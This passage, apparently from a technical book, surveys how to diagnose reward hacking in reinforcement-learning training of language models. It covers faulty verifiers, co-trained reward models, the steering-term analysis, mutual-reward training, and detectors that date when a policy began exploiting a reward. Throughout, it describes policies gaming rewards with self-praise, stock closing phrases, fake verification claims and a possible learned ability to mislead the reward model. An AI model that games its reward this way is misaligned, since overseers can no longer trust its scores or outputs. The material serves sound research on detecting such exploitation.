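An answer extractor finds the final answer in a text so that a program can grade it. A faulty extractor can make the reference measure fall while quality stays the same. If the fault doesn't affect the reward model, the log looks just like one from a run with reward exploitation.

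The risk is greatest when the errors depend on how an answer is written. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls these errors systematic, as opposed to random errors, which are equally likely for any right answer. A systematic error, such as a judge marking down bullet lists, can bend the accuracy curve as the policy's style changes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) simulated several such faults. One verifier rejects right answers inside a common type of formula bracket, which produces a false alarm if the fault is in the reference measure. Another accepts any answer containing a certain keyword, which the policy can exploit if the fault is in the reward.

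Reading rejected answers is usually the quickest way to check whether a drop in measured accuracy is real. Suppose measured accuracy falls from 60 to 40 per cent only because the extractor misses correct answers. True accuracy would still be 60 per cent, so a third of the rejected answers would be right, or about 17 in a random sample of 50. If nearly all 50 are wrong, the decline is real.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) offers a test that needs no human grader: rewrite a correct answer in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. If the verifier rejects the new version, it has made an error. To investigate a particular run, a team can rewrite known correct answers in the style of the latest checkpoint and see whether the rejection rate rises.

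### A search agent with a programmed reward

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with a programmed reward. The agent gained points for overlap with the right answer and for basing its answer on the retrieved text, and it lost points for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The reward was the sum of these components, so a wrong answer could still earn points for looking well researched.

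As mentioned earlier, the book's text puts the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, but its table puts it earlier.

| Step | Training reward | Held-out accuracy | Verma's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | real success |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | exploitation |
| 1,302 | collapsed | "bad" | length and truncation |
| 1,416 | collapsed again | "bad" | reward structure, not length |

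If the table is right, reward and accuracy began to diverge between steps 500 and 1,000. By step 1,302, the reward was falling too, which is characteristic of an optimisation failure. Step 1,302 therefore seems to mark the later collapse rather than the start of exploitation. The test size for the two accuracy figures isn't stated. If the test had about 36 questions from each of six datasets, like some of Verma's early evaluations, the fall in accuracy would be only about 1.7 standard errors, assuming independent errors.

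Training collapsed at step 1,416, after Verma doubled the length limit. Verma takes this as proof that length was not the root cause, but it only suggests that the old limit was not the whole problem, because answers that keep growing will eventually reach any limit. The answer lengths and the share of truncated answers from both attempts would be more informative.

A programmed reward is easier to diagnose in one respect, because each component can have its own curve. In Verma's run, about 88 per cent of answers at step 1,000 passed as grounded in the retrieved text even though accuracy had fallen. Verma then made the extra components count only to the extent that the answer was correct, and reports that the exploitation stopped. A reward model's single score doesn't show which feature of an answer earned it, so finding the exploit requires reading more rollouts.

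### Signatures and next checks

Several of these failures can occur in one run, so a match in the table is only a reason to run the check in the last column.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and reference both rise | Improvement | Look for prompts that repeatedly get worse |
| Reward rises and reference falls on the same answers | Exploitation, or a faulty reference | Read high-reward answers that the reference rejects |
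| Training reward rises, but both measures fall on evaluation answers | Different prompt templates, or overfitting | Run training prompts through the evaluation program |
| Reward falls and reference rises | Mismatch between the two measures | Ask another judge to compare early and late answers |
| Reward and reference level off as entropy falls | Entropy collapse | Sample many answers per prompt and compare them |
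| Reward stalls or falls as entropy rises | Entropy explosion, or an engine mismatch | Measure repetition and compare token probabilities |
| Many groups have identical rewards | Prompts too easy or too hard, or a faulty verifier | Regrade tied groups with average rewards near 0 and 1 |
| Reference falls as more answers hit the length limit | Truncation, possibly caused by exploitation | Evaluate again with a higher limit, and check whether longer answers earn more reward |
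| Both measures fall while KL stays flat | Engine mismatch | Compare both programs' probabilities for the same tokens |
| Reference falls after a change in answer format | Faulty extractor | Read 50 rejected answers and test equivalent formats |

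## Updating the reward model during training

Most checks on a training run compare rewards from different steps, so they don't work in a co-trained run, where the reward model is updated along with the policy. Updating the reward model should let it learn to reject whatever the policy has just learned to exploit, and Hong and colleagues' co-trained run did avoid the collapse of their fixed-reward run. However, some runs by other teams collapsed despite constant updates, and in one experiment the policy overoptimised the reward model again after every update.

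### Choices before the first update

A team first has to decide where new labels will come from. Hong and colleagues used a rule-based verifier. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a gold reward model to compare fresh answers from the policy (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used critiques written by a much stronger language model. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator, and trained its reward model to rank known good videos above both known bad ones and the generator's latest output. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) avoids outside labels by assuming that the policy's later answers are better than its earlier ones. This needs almost no extra resources, but the labels are wrong whenever the policy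 is getting worse.

Updating the reward model more often keeps it matched to the policy's current outputs, but each update requires labels. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) offers a compromise in which a language model reviews the reward every five steps and changes it only if it finds a fault.

| Study | Source of new labels | What the update changes | Policy steps between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
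| Hong and colleagues | Rule-based verifier, plus rewritten answers | Reward model | 1 |
| Su and colleagues | Videos already ranked by quality | Small scoring head | 1, with 5 to 10 updates each time |
| *EvoRS* | None, but a language model reads the rollouts | Criteria and how scores combine | 5 |
| *EvoLM* | Later answers presumed better | Model that writes rubrics | 50 |
| Ye and Benton | Critiques from a stronger model | Reward model | 250 to 800 |
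| Wolf and colleagues | 7B gold model | Reward model, trained afresh | 6,000 |

A reward model that trains only on the newest answers may become worse at grading ordinary ones, but training on all the data collected so far requires more compute with each update. After a reward model update, the policy can continue from its current state or restart from an earlier checkpoint. Continuing preserves what it has learned, including any undesirable behavior.

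### A reward curve with a moving scale

Updating a reward model during training can shift its scores or make it stricter, as may have happened in Hong and colleagues' co-trained run. The logged reward then reflects changes in both the policy and the reward model's scoring, and the log alone isn't enough to separate them.

The remedy is to save copies of the policy and the reward model during training, have every saved policy answer the same held-out prompts, and score all the answers with every saved reward model. The table below gives mean scores from an invented run in which the reward model is updated at steps 100 and 200.

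| Scored by | Policy at step 0 | Policy at step 100 | Policy at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| After the update at step 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| After the update at step 200 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The logged curve for this run would climb from 0.50 to 0.70, drop to 0.50 at the first update, climb to 0.72 and drop to 0.50 again. With small updates at every step, the drops would be spread out and the curve could stay near 0.50 throughout, much like the curve from Hong and colleagues' co-trained run.

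Scores within a row share a scale, so differences along a row come from the policy. Between steps 0 and 100, the score rises by about 0.2 in all three rows. The policy hadn't trained against two of those reward models, so real improvement is likely. Between steps 100 and 200, the score rises in the first two rows but falls from 0.56 to 0.50 in the third. The policy was training against the second reward model at the time, so the rise in that row is the weakest evidence of improvement. The policy probably found a weakness that the second update then repaired, but the update could also have damaged the reward model. Only a reference measure can show which happened. The step 200 answers whose scores the second update lowered most are the best ones to read first.

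The sizes of score increases in different rows aren't comparable, because an update to the reward model can stretch the scale as well as shift it. A safer figure is the share of prompts on which the later policy's answer gets the higher score, since neither change affects it.

The table takes little compute to make. Ten saved policies, ten reward models and 500 prompts require 5,000 answers and 50,000 scores, and Hong and colleagues' run scored 50,000 rollouts in about six steps. A team that wants a single curve can keep a fixed set of answers from the starting policy, rescore them after each reward model update, and subtract their mean score from the current policy's. In the invented run, the difference is 0 at the start, 0.20 at step 100 and 0.15 at step 200, which shows the possible decline.

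*EvoRS* makes a similar comparison before each update takes effect. The program scores the same recent rollouts with the current reward and several proposed replacements, and adopts a replacement only if it corrects the fault without disturbing scores that were already sound.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy in four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these comparisons, and trained the policy against it with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds, far more than usual in this field.

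In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original checkpoint kept a positive gold score even at high KL, regardless of which comparisons their reward model was trained on. Training the reward model on comparisons pooled from all rounds worked best. Gains flattened after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting.

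Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds gave the last reward model four times as much data as using only the newest comparisons. In another setting, training the reward model on a sample from all four rounds, no larger than one round's data, did only slightly better than training it on the newest data alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from the amount of data, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing.

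The setting with only the newest comparisons is also informative about Hong and colleagues' result, which could have come from extra labels or from labels on the current policy's answers. Here the first and fourth reward models learned from equal amounts of data, and both policies started from the same checkpoint. The main difference was that the fourth reward model had learned from answers by an already optimised policy, and it held up much better at high KL. Coverage of the policy's new outputs therefore seems to help even without extra data. (This setting had only four seeds.)

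Continuing from the previous round's policy gave the worst results. These policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with a mean gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted each time, with reward models trained on data sampled in the same way, improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, since a better reward model can reinforce good answers only if the policy still produces some. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement but never matched a full restart, and the worst seeds did not recover.

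Old reward models were less useful than old data. Averaging the models' scores or weights was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results from pooled data.

Average scores also made the reward models look better than they were. The proxy's mean score moved closer to the gold model's over the rounds, but the two score distributions still moved apart at high KL in every round, so the models still disagreed on some individual answers.

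### The steering term

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs may also make matters worse. The policy determines what the reward model learns from, so each policy update indirectly affects future rewards, and ordinary training ignores this effect.

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, and $L(\theta,\phi)$ is the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs. Retraining to convergence gives the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that minimise this loss. If the policy is to do well after retraining, it should maximise $J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and by the chain rule the gradient is

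$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{policy term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}, \qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi\,\partial \theta}.$$

PPO and GRPO follow the policy term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The steering term measures how a change in the policy's outputs would change the retrained reward model, and how that would change the reward.

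The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex in $\phi$, meaning it curves upward in every direction. Each policy then has exactly one best reward model, which changes gradually as the policy does. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, because many parameter settings can fit the data equally well. The formula also describes a reward model that trains nearly to convergence between policy updates, whereas Hong and colleagues made one small update per step.

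Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximate steering term to the reward. For a reward model trained with squared error against true quality $U$, the term for one answer is

$$-\,(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r \rVert^2,$$

where the squared gradient measures how easily training changes that answer's score. Suppose one answer has a score of 8 and a true quality of 5, and another has 7 for both. Ordinary training prefers the first. If the squared gradient is 0.5 and the term has a weight of 1, the first answer loses 1.5 points and ends at 6.5, while the second stays at 7. The policy therefore learns from the better answer.

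Besides saving computation, the approximate steering term always lowers the score of an overrated answer, because it depends only on that answer's own error. The exact term depends on how training on one answer changes the scores of all the policy's answers, so an overrated answer could earn a bonus if training on it raised other scores. A policy that planned ahead perfectly might then learn to mislead the reward model.

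True quality is normally unknown, so a second version of the method estimates the error from two successive reward models. In its simplest form, the estimate is the latest score minus the previous one, which compares scores down a column of the invented table. If the last update lowered an answer's score, the method lowers it further.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At each of 500 iterations, the policy generated eight answers and was trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. They then compared the final policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using a Qwen model as the judge.

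| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-error correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated-error correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| True-error against estimated-error correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version with the true error had an advantage unrelated to planning ahead, because it used the model that supplied the preference labels when choosing among the eight answers, and ordinary training didn't. Choosing answers directly by that model's preferences would show how much of the 63 per cent came from the extra information. The estimated version is the fairer test, and its lead is small. The published p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Neither win rate shows whether the ordinary run ever collapsed, since detecting a collapse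 would require scores from several points in training.

### Correct labels and limited reward models

Hong and colleagues' run seems to contradict this argument, since retraining at every step went well. This may be partly because a rule-based verifier supplied labels that neither the policy nor the reward model could influence. Independent labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reward models in Gauthier and colleagues' experiments also learned from them, in both the ordinary and the corrected runs. Those labels came from either the true quality function or a frozen language model.

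The capacity of the reward model is a more likely explanation. In a toy problem with a known quality function, Gauthier and colleagues used a reward model with two layers of 32 units. The ordinary policy first approached the best answer and then drifted away. Larger reward models made this much less likely. A large reward model can lower the score of an exploited answer without changing its other scores, while a small one may have to introduce errors elsewhere, which the policy can exploit next. The toy reward model also learned from a buffer of only 50 recent samples, so it could forget earlier corrections.

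In the Llama experiment, only the reward model's final layer could change. Hong and colleagues' VerifyRM has 1.5 billion parameters and an easier task, because it can compare each answer with a reference. The two results conflict only if the steering argument is meant to apply to every reward model. One test would be to repeat Hong and colleagues' run with all but VerifyRM's last layer frozen. If the run collapsed, trainable capacity would be a likely explanation for the different results. If it stayed stable, the reference answers or the short training time would be more likely.

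### Scalar scores and written critiques

Ye and Benton trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. Training directly on Claude's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100. A fixed reward model, made by giving the original Qwen model Claude's grading instructions, achieved 8 per cent of that gain before overoptimisation began.

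They then trained reward models on Claude's judgments and updated them with judgments of new stories. One version learned only to predict the score. After each update, its agreement with Claude on the current stories rose sharply, but within 200 steps the policy was overoptimising against the reward model again. Another version learned to write out Claude's full critique before giving a score. With the same amount of data, it was far more robust and achieved the whole gain. With about 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 per update, it still achieved about 80 per cent of the gain.

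The sawtooth pattern in the scalar run shows that even after a successful update, the policy can overoptimise the reward model again before the next one. The full-critique run with matching data updated its reward model every 800 steps. If the scalar run used the same interval, its policy spent most of each round training against a reward model it had already overoptimised. More frequent updates might have helped, but they would have required more judgments overall or fewer per update.

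These curves show agreement as a correlation, which avoids the problem of the moving scale. For each prompt $x$, Ye and Benton correlate the advantages $A$ that the two sets of scores would produce, then average over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}} \mid x]}{\sigma(A_{\text{expert}}\mid x)\;\sigma(A_{\text{proxy}}\mid x)}\right].$$

A positive correlation means that the expert's score should improve after a very small update that changes each answer's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage. Real updates also affect answers that weren't in the batch, and in later rounds of some runs the expert's score fell while the correlation was still positive. A positive correlation is therefore only weak evidence that training is still helping, though a drop is a useful warning. Measuring the correlation accurately takes on the order of a thousand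 expert scores, so few teams could do it at every step.

Updating only the reward model's instructions worked less well. Ye and Benton rewrote its grading rubric over four rounds and got at most 35 per cent of the possible gain. Nearly all of that gain came by the end of the first round after a rewrite. In later rounds the policy's reward was close to the maximum even under the new rubric, so the policy had little left to learn from.

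Like Liu, Yu and colleagues' most successful judges, these reward models imitated a stronger model's written reasoning. Claude supplied both the training judgments and the reference score, so the policy could have learned to fool Claude too. Ye and Benton report that longer training on Claude's scores led to repetitive outputs, and they chose by hand where to end that run. A second expert model from another developer would make the result more convincing. Each method also had only one or two seeds.

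### Collapse despite constant updates

Su and colleagues' video experiments are a clear case where updating the reward model was not enough by itself. Their reward model is a small head that takes the video generator's internal features as input. They train the generator directly on the reward's gradient, which exploits the reward model's errors much faster than reinforcement learning on text does. The step counts therefore don't carry over to language models, but the order of events is still informative.

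With a fixed reward model and a penalty for drifting from real videos, the mean reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of videos with noticeable motion fell from 68 to 28 per cent. Su and colleagues then updated the reward head continually but left out some of their other safeguards. The share with noticeable motion rose to 84 per cent at step 350, then fell to 71 per cent at step 400 and 17 per cent at step 450. At a lower learning rate, it peaked near 90 per cent and fell to 19 per cent by step 750.

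Some quality measures improved during the collapse. The score for subject consistency between frames rose from 94.6 to 97.1 in the faster run, because a nearly still video changes little from frame to frame.

The cause seems to have been the generator's target score of 0.9, which it could never reach because the updated reward model gave real and generated videos alike about 0.55. The objective therefore changed the generator at every step, whether or not its videos needed improving. In the full method, the target is the score of a real video for the same prompt, and the objective stops changing the generator when its video scores as high, which happened on 44 per cent of steps. GRPO with a learned reward has no such stopping point.

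The full method also pulls the features of generated videos toward those of real videos. At step 600, 87 per cent of its videos moved and it had the best overall average, though the appendix lists 82 and 85 per cent for what appear to be the same settings. The slower run without these safeguards had collapsed by step 750, which is later than step 600, so a longer run of the full method would be a fairer test of stability.

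### Rewards from a second model's votes

Some methods have no separate reward model to update. In self-rewarding training, the policy answers a problem several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches its majority answer. The reward rises as the answers become more alike, whether or not they are right. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two models at once and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer.

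In a simplified analysis of one prompt, a model that rewards itself ends up always right if its chance of answering correctly starts above one half, and always wrong if it starts below. When two models reward each other and have equal learning rates, both end up right if $p_A + p_B > 1$ and both wrong if the sum is below 1, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their starting chances of answering correctly. For example, starting chances of 0.9 and 0.2 lead both models to the right answer, although the weaker model would end up always wrong if it rewarded itself.

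Mutual rewards can also do harm. With starting chances of 0.6 and 0.3, the first model would have succeeded with self-rewarding, but mutual rewards make both fail. If all pairs of starting chances were equally likely, mutual rewards would make both models right on half of the prompts and both wrong on the other half, while self-rewarding would also leave each model right on half. The theorem therefore predicts higher accuracy from mutual rewards only if the models tend to know different things and are right often enough overall.

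In *Co-RL*, training stayed stable when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewarded each other, but collapsed late in the run when models rewarded themselves by majority vote. By the end, the self-rewarded models were about 22 points less accurate on MATH500 than the mutually rewarded ones. The gap is only 2 to 5 points in the paper's main results table, presumably because the table uses earlier checkpoints. Two other self-rewarding methods, which reward confidence instead of agreement, showed a different pattern, in which the spread of rewards shrank and answers became excessively long.

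With mutual rewards, it is also useful to log how often the two models' majority answers agree. Across several model pairs, agreement at the end of training averaged 80 per cent for models from the same family and 68 per cent for models from different families, and lower agreement was associated with larger gains. Rising agreement will raise the reward even if both models are converging on the same mistakes, so the majority answers need checking against an answer key on at least some problems.

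*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. The policy's reward comes from a rule-based verifier throughout, not from the model's judgments, although the name suggests a co-trained reward. *SPARK* can therefore show whether practice at judging makes a model better at solving, but it provides no evidence about policies exploiting a learned reward.

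### Freezing the judge

Another option is to update the grading criteria and freeze the model that applies them. In *EvoLM*, an 8-billion-parameter model writes answers and rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge scores the answers against the rubrics. The larger model learns to write better answers for 50 steps, then spends the next 50 learning to write rubrics that widen the gap between the judge's scores for a preferred answer and another answer.

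Training can't corrupt a frozen judge, and any change in how it scores a given answer must come from the rubric, which people can read. A team can also rescore old answers with new rubrics and know that nothing else has changed. But the judge keeps whatever weaknesses it started with.

A frozen judge also can't correct wrong labels. Suppose the policy starts ending its answers with a claim to have checked them. Later answers then contain the claim and earlier ones don't, so a rubric that rewards the claim separates the two perfectly and earns the rubric writer a high reward. The next 50 policy steps then make the claim more common. Gauthier and colleagues warn about this loop, but here the labels are also wrong.

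The final scores show no sign of a severe failure of this kind. After 500 policy steps, the *EvoLM* policy averaged 69.3 per cent on twelve benchmarks. Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it gave 68.3, untrained rubrics from the same model gave 67.5, and a fixed scalar reward model gave 59.7. But two coding benchmarks account for all of the lead over untrained rubrics, and on open-ended chat, where style matters most, the co-trained policy scored lower, at 42.2 per cent compared with 45.9. It's also unclear which labels produced the main result. The paper describes a method that mixes three ways of making pairs, but its ablation table lists comparing later answers with earlier ones as the main setting and reports only 67.8 for the mixture.

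The length of the alternating phases mattered little. Phases of 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps gave averages of 67.9, 68.5, 68.6, 69.3 and 68.7 per cent. Judge size had no consistent effect either. A 4-billion-parameter judge gave 66.5 per cent and a 14-billion-parameter judge gave 69.0. Differences of a point or two in these results, including the one between co-training and training in sequence, may well be due to chance.

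*EvoRS* also keeps its judge frozen but changes the criteria, how it converts verdicts to scores, and how it combines those scores. In role-play, the starting policy scored 60.9 on a benchmark rated by three outside judges. Training with a fixed rubric lowered this to 59.9, and training with the evolving reward raised it to 65.7. Predefined hacking patterns appeared in 5.3 per cent of outputs with the evolving reward and 7.4 per cent with the fixed rubric.

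Li, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the finished reward would work without further updates, a test that still needs to be run on Hong and colleagues' reward model. They froze the reward from the end of the evolving run and trained a new policy against it from the start. That policy scored 60.6 on role-play, slightly below the untrained policy and 5 points below the policy trained with the changing reward. On writing, using the frozen final reward lowered the score by only 0.7 points. At least for role-play, most of the benefit came from changing the reward as the policy changed, so a team that reused the finished reward for its next model would have lost that benefit.

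## Automatic detectors and the decision to stop a run

Reading rollouts is often the only way to identify an exploit, but a run can produce thousands of them per step, far more than a team can read. Several groups have therefore built programs to detect exploitation automatically. Testing such a program requires runs where it is already known when exploitation began, such as the CHERRL runs by Wang and colleagues, each of which has one planted bias.

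### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model that investigates a finished log. Its copy of the log includes the rubric and each rollout's step, prompt, answer and reward, but leaves out the unbiased score, the bonus and anything else that would reveal the planted bias. The agent has tools to read rollouts, check for common shortcuts, run its own Python code and keep a list of hypotheses.

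The agent usually starts by comparing rollouts from early, middle and late steps. If the late ones share an odd feature, it counts how often that feature appears at various steps, finds where the count rises, and samples more steps around that point. It then reports an onset with its evidence, or raises no alert if the evidence supports no explanation. In one trace from the HealthBench lexical run, the agent noticed that late answers tended to close with "feel free" and traced the phrase's rise to step 91, which matches the reference onset. An earlier version of the agent, which used a different language model, looked mainly at the first and last steps of the VerInstruct lexical run. It recognised the exploit but dated its onset to step 631, the end of the log, instead of step 116.

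People can use the same method by hand. Counting a phrase every 100 steps in a 600-step log takes seven checks. Four halvings of the interval in which the count rises then narrow the onset to about six steps. This works only if the phrase spreads steadily rather than coming and going.

The table compares two versions of the agent with Claude Code and with step-by-step monitors. Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, could read the same log and write scripts, but had no special tools or procedure. The step-by-step monitors judged three rollouts from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing steps. "Distance outside range" is the number of steps by which an estimated onset fell outside the range of plausible onsets.

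| Detector | Language model | Total error, in steps | Distance outside range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent | Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
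| Monitor without rewards | Qwen3.5-plus | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Monitor with rewards | Qwen3.5-plus | 300 | 255 | 3 |

The best agent's errors total 120 steps over six runs, an average of 20 per run. The VerInstruct format run accounts for 82 of those steps, though the agent's estimated onset for that run still fell within the 142-step range of plausible onsets. The monitors' totals cover only the three runs in which they raised an alert.

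Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus and the best detection agent used the same language model, so comparing them shows what the agent's special procedure adds. Claude Code's total error over six runs was 78 steps larger because of a single run, VerInstruct lexical, which it dated 104 steps late and the detection agent dated 16 steps late. On the other five runs together, Claude Code was off by 94 steps and the detection agent by 104. The procedure may prevent an occasional large mistake, but six runs are too few to establish that. A team that already has a coding agent could probably get much of the benefit by telling it to compare many steps.

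The step-by-step monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. A friendly closing phrase in a medical answer is suspicious only when nearly every answer has it. Showing the monitors the rewards didn't help. But the monitors also read much less than the best agent, about 0.1 million tokens per run compared with 1.7 million, so some of the difference may come from the amount of reading. Even with the extra reading, the best agent cost only about 5 cents per run. The most expensive version of Claude Code cost $1.56.

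A detector can date an exploit accurately and still misidentify it. In the HealthBench self-praise run, the agent with Qwen3.5-397B was only one step off, but it described the exploit as a format template. Penalising templates would have left the self-praise in place.

All six runs contained exploitation, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues also had two runs whose planted bias the policy never exploited, and two without a planted bias. Giving the agent those logs would show how often it raises false alarms. The six runs were also favourable test cases because each had a single planted bias with a sizeable bonus, and the agent was looking for the kind of failure that was present, with tools designed for it. Wang and colleagues had already used at least one of the six, VerInstruct lexical, while developing the agent. Several weak biases at once would be harder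 to separate, and they leave that case to future work.

The agent also worked on complete logs, in which the exploit had often been obvious for hundreds of steps, so we don't know how soon it would raise an alert during a run. One could find out by giving it the log up to step 50, then up to step 100, and so on, and recording when it first raises an alert.

The agent sees only the proxy reward, so it can establish that a phrase has spread and that high-scoring answers contain it, but not that the answers have become worse. An alert is therefore a good reason to read rollouts and run an extra evaluation before deciding whether to stop the run.

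### Predicting exploitation from the previous checkpoint

Abahana tried to predict exploitation before it happened, using the 1,920 comparisons between a policy's answers to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was used to predict whether the reward would rise while the main judge's rating fell. Its inputs came only from the earlier checkpoint and included the reward, the two judges' ratings, KL, answer length, repetition and the reward model's uncertainty.

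The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.821, which means that it gives a randomly chosen case of exploitation a higher probability than a randomly chosen other case about 82 per cent of the time. At the threshold used, precision was 0.167 and recall was 0.789.

The test set held 576 comparisons, 30 per cent of the total, and about 38 of them (6.6 per cent) were cases of exploitation.

| | Exploitation | No exploitation | Total |
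|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| **No alarm** | 8 | 388 | 396 |

Five of every six alarms were false, so a rule that stopped training at every alarm would usually stop it unnecessarily. The model is still useful for choosing what to review. A reviewer who checked all 180 alarms would find 30 of the 38 cases, about two and a half times as many as the 12 or so found by checking 180 comparisons at random. Abahana likewise recommends the model for deciding which answers deserve expensive review.

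The threshold matters as much as the type of model. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had almost the same ROC-AUC (0.813) but raised only about 17 alarms, of which four were correct. A team can set the threshold based on how many answers it has time to read.

Performance on a new run would probably be worse. The split assigned comparisons to training and test sets at random, without holding out whole prompts or runs. There were only 64 prompts, with about 30 comparisons each, so nearly every test prompt also appeared in training, and so did every run with a fair number of comparisons. Using the published counts to rank comparisons only by how often exploitation occurred in their training setting gives a ROC-AUC of about 0.75. Measurements such as KL differ between settings, so much of the model's score could have come from identifying the setting.

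The model may also have learned regression to the mean, which has little to do with training. Its largest coefficient was for the main judge's previous rating. A higher previous rating made a warning more likely, as did a lower previous reward. After an answer with an unusually high rating and an unusually low reward, the next answer will tend to have a lower rating and a higher reward, and that change counts as exploitation. The same would happen with two answers sampled from one checkpoint. Running the model on such pairs would show how many of its correct predictions come from chance variation.

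Abahana also reports a nearly perfect version, with a ROC-AUC of 1.000 for the random forest. This version uses the changes in reward and rating between the two checkpoints, which also define exploitation, so Abahana treats it only as a sanity check. This kind of overlap between inputs and labels is worth checking for when evaluating another team's detector.

### Signals from the reward model

Other detectors use the reward model itself to find answers whose scores are unreliable. The simplest method is to train several reward models from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Suppose three models score one answer 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2.0, but only because one model scored it far above the other two. If many high-reward answers show this kind of disagreement, the policy is probably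 producing answers unlike those in the reward models' training data. Scores from pairwise reward models need a common baseline before they can be compared, such as each model's mean score on a fixed set of answers.

Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because every member gave high scores to some exploits. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, which is too expensive for most teams.

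Dropout takes less computation because it estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. The program scores an answer several times, randomly switching off some of the model's internal units each time, and takes the standard deviation of the scores. Abahana used four passes with a dropout rate of 0.1. A standard deviation estimated from four values is typically off by around 40 per cent, so the value for any one answer is very rough. In the early-warning model, uncertainty had one of the smallest coefficients, with a negative sign, so higher uncertainty made a warning slightly less likely. The sign means little because the model includes so many related measurements, but the result doesn't support using dropout alone as an alarm.

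Abahana also subtracted the uncertainty from the reward during training. If $R$ is the reward model's score, $u$ the uncertainty and $T$ a fixed scaling factor, the policy was trained on

$$\frac{R - \lambda u}{T}.$$

In the aggressive PPO setting, exploitation fell from 37 of 256 comparisons to 29 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 28 with $\lambda = 0.5$. The 95 per cent intervals for both reductions include zero, and each setting was run only once, so the benefit is uncertain.

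Another group of methods looks at the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for an answer before converting them to a score. Miao and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to keep only information relevant to preferences in this representation, and found that overoptimised answers tended to lie far from ordinary ones. Their Cluster Separation Index measures this. The program groups the current policy's answers into clusters $C_i$ and finds the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the model before reinforcement learning. The index is

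$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\,d_i,$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of answers in the cluster. Suppose 480 of 500 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.1, and the other 20 form one at a distance of 5. The large cluster contributes 48 and the small one 100. The index can therefore rise sharply when only 4 per cent of answers have changed, well before the change would be obvious in an average.

The index has no natural threshold. It also grows with the number of answers, so every evaluation must use the same number of answers. Like KL, it measures how unusual the answers are, not how good they are, so a distant cluster mainly helps people choose which answers to read first. In a co-trained run, each update also changes the representation, so the program has to process the original answers again before comparing distances.

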